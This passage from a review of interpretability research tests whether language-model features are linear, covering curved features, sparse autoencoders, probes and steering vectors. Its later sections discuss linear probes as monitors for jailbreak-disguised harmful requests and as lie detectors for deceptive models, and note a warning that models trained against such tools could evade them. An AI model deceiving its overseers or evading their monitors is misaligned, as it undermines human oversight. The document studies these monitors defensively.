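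A later experiment is a reason for caution about such causal claims. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B about months up to 95 months ahead, which the model works out using number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It answered 36.3% correctly. They then fine-tuned it to make the circles for the starting month and the offset more regular, without training on the answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But copying only the improved circles into the original model gave 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions with the largest changes recovered most of the gain. The improved circles alone therefore don't explain the better answers. This problem affects the weekday experiment less, because that experiment moved the representation to a different day and the model's answer changed to match.

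### Multidimensional does not mean nonlinear

Engels and colleagues first released their paper in May 2024 under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That title started a discussion among interpretability researchers about what "linear" meant, and the team changed the word to "One-Dimensionally Linear" in the published version. According to a footnote, each circle is linear in that it lies within a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

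In the July 2024 Anthropic update, Chris Olah drew a distinction, which came out of the same discussion, between one-dimensional features and features that add and scale. He also worked out that for a curved feature to scale, every point on the curve must belong to a ray from the origin. Moving out along the ray makes the feature stronger, and changing the feature's value means changing the angle. As the feature fades, the whole curve shrinks to zero. The weekday data fit this description well because the radius of the circle in GPT-2 varies with the intensity of the feature, so the overall shape is closer to a cone.

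Each ray acts like an ordinary direction for one fixed value, such as "Tuesday", so probes and steering vectors for single values can work even if the feature is a circle. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling failed.

### When size carries the meaning

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a representation that does break the scaling rule. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. A GRU is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single memory vector. In the smallest networks, the direction of a token's vector identifies the token, and the vector's length gives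 the token's position in the sequence.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the size shrinks tenfold with each position. The sequence a, b, c is then stored as

h = e_a + 0.1e_b + 0.01e_c.

The network reads the largest part and outputs a. It then removes that part, which leaves b's part as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. Multiplying b's part by 10 moves b to the first position rather than making it more strongly present.

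They tested three accounts of the code by editing the memory vector and counting how often the network repeated the correspondingly changed sequence.

| Numbers in the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
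| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the onion account works in the two smallest networks, while the larger ones have linear subspaces. Linear probes failed on the 64-number network, and only probes that removed one token at a time could recover the sequence. An onion can still be edited linearly, though. The successful edit added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position.

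There is little evidence that this extends to transformers. The small GRUs lacked room for a separate direction for every token in every position, which would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also fit many features into a limited residual stream, and they suspect that onions could form there, but they did not test this. They also note that an onion gives access only in sequence or in reverse. A transformer has less need of one, because attention can access any earlier token directly. Lee and colleagues' September 2026 table of counterexamples still lists the onion only in the GRU.

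Language models do show a milder failure of addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how they represent a distribution's mean and spread. If the two features added, one curve for the mean and one for the spread would predict the activation for every combination, but these predictions missed the real activations. Treating mean and spread as a single feature on a curved sheet can restore additivity, but such a change of feature needs separate evidence, as it did in OthelloGPT.

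### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model computing with a curve. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

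The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own suggests a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about breaking the line.

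Attention heads compare the character count with the line width. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. The current token's activation encodes the count i, and the previous line break's activation encodes the width k. In some heads, the matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that count i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. These heads therefore attend to the line break when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A single head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

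A single direction would not allow this, because with one number per token the matrices could only rescale, and the score would be proportional to i × k. That product keeps growing as the line fills, so it doesn't peak near the line width. A straight line would also require very large activations for the highest counts to keep all 150 far enough apart, whereas a curve through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct with activations of similar length.

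The final decision is linear again. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Similar curves exist elsewhere, but not for every ordered quantity. Todd and colleagues worked with a helix-like representation of character count in Llama 3.1 8B. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied other quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They report curved one-dimensional manifolds for bracket depth and table columns, but over 90% of the variance between values lay along one direction, so a straight line would describe these nearly as well. The representation of indentation spanned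 two or three dimensions, and that of numbers' order of magnitude spanned four or five, with no clear ordering.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls manifolds ubiquitous in language models. Moving activations along the curves for colour and temperature changed the outputs smoothly, which is good evidence that models use some of these manifolds. But nobody has measured what share of all features is curved. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) notes that the geometric structures found earlier were either flat, such as maps of US states, or one-dimensional, such as months and historical years. People already knew the shape of each of these subjects before they looked for it in a model.

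### Steering along the curve

If a feature's values lie on a curve, steering should follow that curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves.

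The first two columns of numbers below show the correlation between activation distances and distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
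| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so if the steps are fairly even, distances along one will almost automatically match distances along the other. The steering results are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any answer of the right kind. This fits the worked example, in which the straight path passes close to the centre and the signal for the days in between is weak.

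They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs smoothly along the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The pattern also held for arbitrary words that the prompt arranged on a 5-by-5 grid, so it does not depend on an arrangement learned in training.

However, the straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so the straight one works equally well for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". Wurgaft and colleagues also chose tasks with a known structure, in which the answer is a value on the curve. They needed the correct order of the values to fit the curve. They leave open whether refusal or sycophancy, which matter far more for safety, have a comparable geometry.

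### What a curve leaves of Millidge's thesis

Millidge can reply that a curve inside a small linear subspace is still open to linear reading. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes this precise. Write the contribution of a feature with value z as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where the u's are fixed directions and the f's are functions of z. A linear probe w then reads (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z), some weighted mixture of those functions. If the values lie evenly along a straight line, a probe can recover only z itself. Each further dimension that the curve bends into adds another function that a probe can read.

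In Llama 2 7B, Modell found that the release dates of songs, films and books lie on such a curve. Probes could read the year and could also partly separate the decades (R² between 0.34 and 0.44). One threshold can separate works from before and after 1975 if the dates lie on a straight line, but it can pick out the 1970s only if they lie on a suitable curve. Curves are therefore useful to a network whose parts read linearly, so they indirectly support Millidge's broader idea.

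The reply preserves a weaker form of the first of Millidge's four claims, in which features occupy small subspaces and their contributions add. Weekdays and character counts are not single directions, so his 90% figure depends on whether a circle counts as linear. These experiments don't affect his claim about weights, because none of them merged networks.

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge expected that finding a feature's direction would let people amplify the feature, remove it and interpolate along it. This holds only in part for features that lie on a curve. Amplifying still works along a ray, and removal works if one deletes the whole subspace, but interpolating along a straight line fails because the line leaves the curve.

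The evidence for curved features most weakens the claim that little would stand in the way of understanding once superposition was solved. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues found the six dimensions that hold the character count, but to explain how the model determines when to break a line, they also needed to know the shape of the curve and how each attention head rotates it.

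## Whether linear tools brought understanding and control

Millidge predicted that understanding would follow once someone solved superposition, and that linear methods would give strong control even before then. He thought researchers might be "surprisingly close to success at automated interpretability". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main test of the prediction about understanding, while probes and steering vectors test the one about control.

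### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition makes activations ambiguous. When a space has more feature directions than dimensions, many combinations of features add up to the same vector. An SAE looks for combinations in which few features are active. In the standard form, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

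z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction of fixed length, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of z is the strength of one direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. If the directions could grow, the SAE could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

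In the earlier example, the directions were u = (0.6, 0.8) for "French", v = (0.8, −0.6) for "question" and w = (1, 0) for "about sport". A sentence that is French to strength 2 and has no other feature gives the activation 2u = (1.2, 1.6). Strengths cannot be negative, so 2u is the only way to build this vector. If the sentence is also a question to strength 1, the activation is 2u + 1v = (2, 1), and the strengths add up to 3. But 1.25u + 1.25w gives the same vector with a total of 2.5, so the penalty is lower for the wrong answer, "French and about sport". This kind of error is rarer in thousands of dimensions, but it still occurs when too many features are active at once.

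An SAE learns its directions without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Usually a language model reads texts on which a direction is active, writes a description of the direction, and uses that description to predict where the direction is active in new texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the direction's interpretability score.

Early results were encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), SAE features scored consistently higher than the baselines for interpretability, even on randomly chosen pieces of text. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. So some SAE directions are interpretable and can change behaviour, but Millidge's forecast requires a dictionary that covers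 nearly everything the network represents.

### What the dictionaries miss

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct. For SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activation h to the error h − ĥ. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. This predictable part suggests that SAEs miss whole linear subspaces, and it shrinks as they get wider. In the middle layers, at a given sparsity, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, so larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to remove it.

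Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part "nonlinear error", but it could arise even if the network stored only linear features, because the SAE's encoder is itself nonlinear. They tested this explanation by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear part barely changed. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause, although the search used the same dictionary and so could not correct wrong directions. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise.

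An SAE can reconstruct activations well even with the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

Real language models come with no list of true features, so researchers have relied on interpretability scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, SAEs scored similarly on the trained and random versions. The gap was clearer in small models, which fits an earlier Anthropic result on one-layer transformers. A control that gave every word fresh random noise as its input scored near chance, so the test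 can detect a complete lack of structure.

Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature was active on one token or on many. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random ones they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and even a random network's activations carry information about which word it received. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the network learned. There is stronger evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because amplifying it changed what the model wrote.

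### One curve, many features

Curved features cause a different difficulty. An SAE could represent the circle of weekdays with a few directions that serve as coordinates for every day, or with a separate direction for each day. The interpretability company Goodfire calls these solutions compact capture and shattering in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* In real models, its researchers found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, in which many partly redundant directions each cover a stretch of the curve and overlap with others. For temperature, one feature was labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another covered extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its stretch, but neither indicates that the model has a temperature scale.

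The full paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each curve, the researchers added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the curve those features reconstructed. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so no compact group of features captured it. On the curve for calendar years, some features tracked the last digit and were active for one year in each decade, while others tracked the decade.

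The paper argues that dilution explains several earlier complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve differently and so appear inconsistent. Steering with one feature may push the activation off the curve. These explanations are plausible, but showing that dilution occurs does not show that it caused those failures.

Goodfire's researchers could partly repair the damage by grouping features by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and revealed an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Grouping features by how similar their directions are, as in the search that found the weekday circle in GPT-2, worked poorly in their comparison. They consider the repair a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

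The best recent evidence for SAEs comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then under suitable conditions a small SAE should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. This contradicts the common view that features split into ever finer ones as SAEs grow. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in larger ones.

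These results are good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary. But Peng and colleagues tested finished embeddings, not the middle layers of a model that writes text. A feature can also be stable without the network using it.

### Storing a feature and reading it

It is tempting to treat the failures of SAEs as failures of linearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed why this doesn't follow. They separated two requirements that researchers often treat as one. Linear storage is the familiar sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m. Linear access means that for each feature i there is also a probe bᵢ whose dot product with h gives zᵢ, up to a small error ε. If we scale the probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, its reading is

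bᵢ·h = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

Interference is the sum of the overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ between feature i's probe and the directions of the other active features, each multiplied by that other feature's strength. Suppose that at most k features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the reading is accurate to within ε, because at most k overlaps add up. Random directions for m features have overlaps below μ once the space has about log(m)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives about k² log(m)/ε² dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, since linear access needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

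A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, because it can search for the sparsest combination of features that explains the whole activation instead of reading each feature separately. If the number of active features doubles, the nonlinear decoder needs roughly twice as many dimensions, while linear probes need almost four times as many. In both cases, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

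A network could therefore store every feature along a fixed direction and still have too many active at once for linear probes to separate. An SAE would struggle with such a network too, because its encoder is a linear probe with an added constant and a ReLU, and Garg and colleagues showed that these additions hardly raise the number of readable features. Whether probes and SAEs fail this way in practice depends on how many features are active at once in real models.

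Even if this defence of linearity holds, Millidge's simple tools could not read features that are stored linearly but are not linearly accessible. Such features would also be hard for the network itself to use in a single step, because the neurons in the next layer of a transformer also take a linear reading before adding a constant and applying a nonlinear function.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not so far brought the understanding that Millidge predicted. But he predicted it would follow once someone solved superposition, which SAEs have not done, so that prediction remains untested. His expectation that a solution was close has held up badly.

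### Probes without a dictionary

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs and plain probes on the same activations. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

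The training set had 4,046 examples. The test set had 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts included harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals.

| Method | Familiar data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE feature | could not fit even the training set | well below the linear probe |
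| Probe on about 20 SAE features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for generalising.

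SAEs were useful at an earlier stage. One of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. It worked because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success.

DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs after this and other disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs succeeded at finding accidental patterns, but simpler methods matched them even there. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that several promising SAE results disappeared once they found a strong baseline. However, Smith and colleagues report that an Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting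 misuse of biology.

The direction that DeepMind's probe found may be a blend of many concepts that together indicate harm, as Smith and colleagues note, rather than a feature of the network. This hardly matters for monitoring, and the probe's success is close to Millidge's prediction that linear methods could work without anyone disentangling the features. A failed SAE is also poor evidence against linearity, since a linear probe recovered the information almost perfectly from the same activations.

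### Lie detectors

Millidge's example of control was an internal lie detector. A lie is harder to detect than a harmful request because it depends on the difference between what a model represents as true and what it writes. Collin Burns's unsupervised method, which Millidge cited, took pairs of opposite answers to the same question and searched for a direction along which one answer consistently scored as true and the other as false. Critics objected that other properties also fit this pattern. If a text mentions what a character believes, the character's opinion of each answer is just as consistent as the truth, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

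Labels remove that ambiguity, because researchers can train a linear probe on examples in which they know whether a model is being honest. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, found in 2025 that linear probes did better than SAE probes on this task. This repeats DeepMind's finding in the setting that Millidge cared about. But the comparison does not show that either kind of probe detects lies reliably. The labels come from situations that researchers set up, so a probe could learn to recognise those situations and miss other kinds of lie. Millidge's warning about training models against interpretability tools also applies to lie detectors.

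### Why steering often fails

Control also means changing behaviour, and linear methods are less reliable at this. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. One was a preference for small immediate rewards. The model reads a question that offers $10 now or $100 in a week, followed by either the impatient or the patient answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations at layer 13:

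s = average of [h(question, impatient answer) − h(question, patient answer)]

Braun averaged over 250 questions, added s to the activations on 500 new ones, and measured how far this moved the model towards the impatient answer:

effect = (logit of impatient − logit of patient, with steering) − (the same difference without steering)

Steering shifts many behaviours in the intended direction on average, but on some questions it has no effect or the opposite effect. Braun used the share of questions with the opposite effect as a measure of unreliability.

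Steering was more reliable, with larger effects and fewer reversals, when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to the steering vector. The weekday circle is an extreme case, because the seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so they have no average direction.

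More data would not have helped much, because for most behaviours a vector computed from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour.

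Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour's true, nonlinear representation. The measurements fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the differences would scatter in the same way if a dataset combined several behaviours, each with its own direction. The tests also cover only one model, from 2023, and only multiple-choice answers.

Steering was more reliable when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering vector. But Braun points out that the two groups can overlap along the line between their averages and still be easy for a linear classifier to separate. A probe can then work well even when the steering vector does not. Garg and colleagues proved that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, a larger difference than in the earlier rescaling example.

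The evidence therefore supports his forecast about control more than his forecast about understanding, though the evidence for control is mainly about detection. A probe only has to find one direction for a property that someone has already chosen and labelled, while an SAE has to find all the features without labels. This makes probes much easier to get right but limits what they can contribute to understanding. DeepMind's probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises that intent, and it wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody had thought to label.
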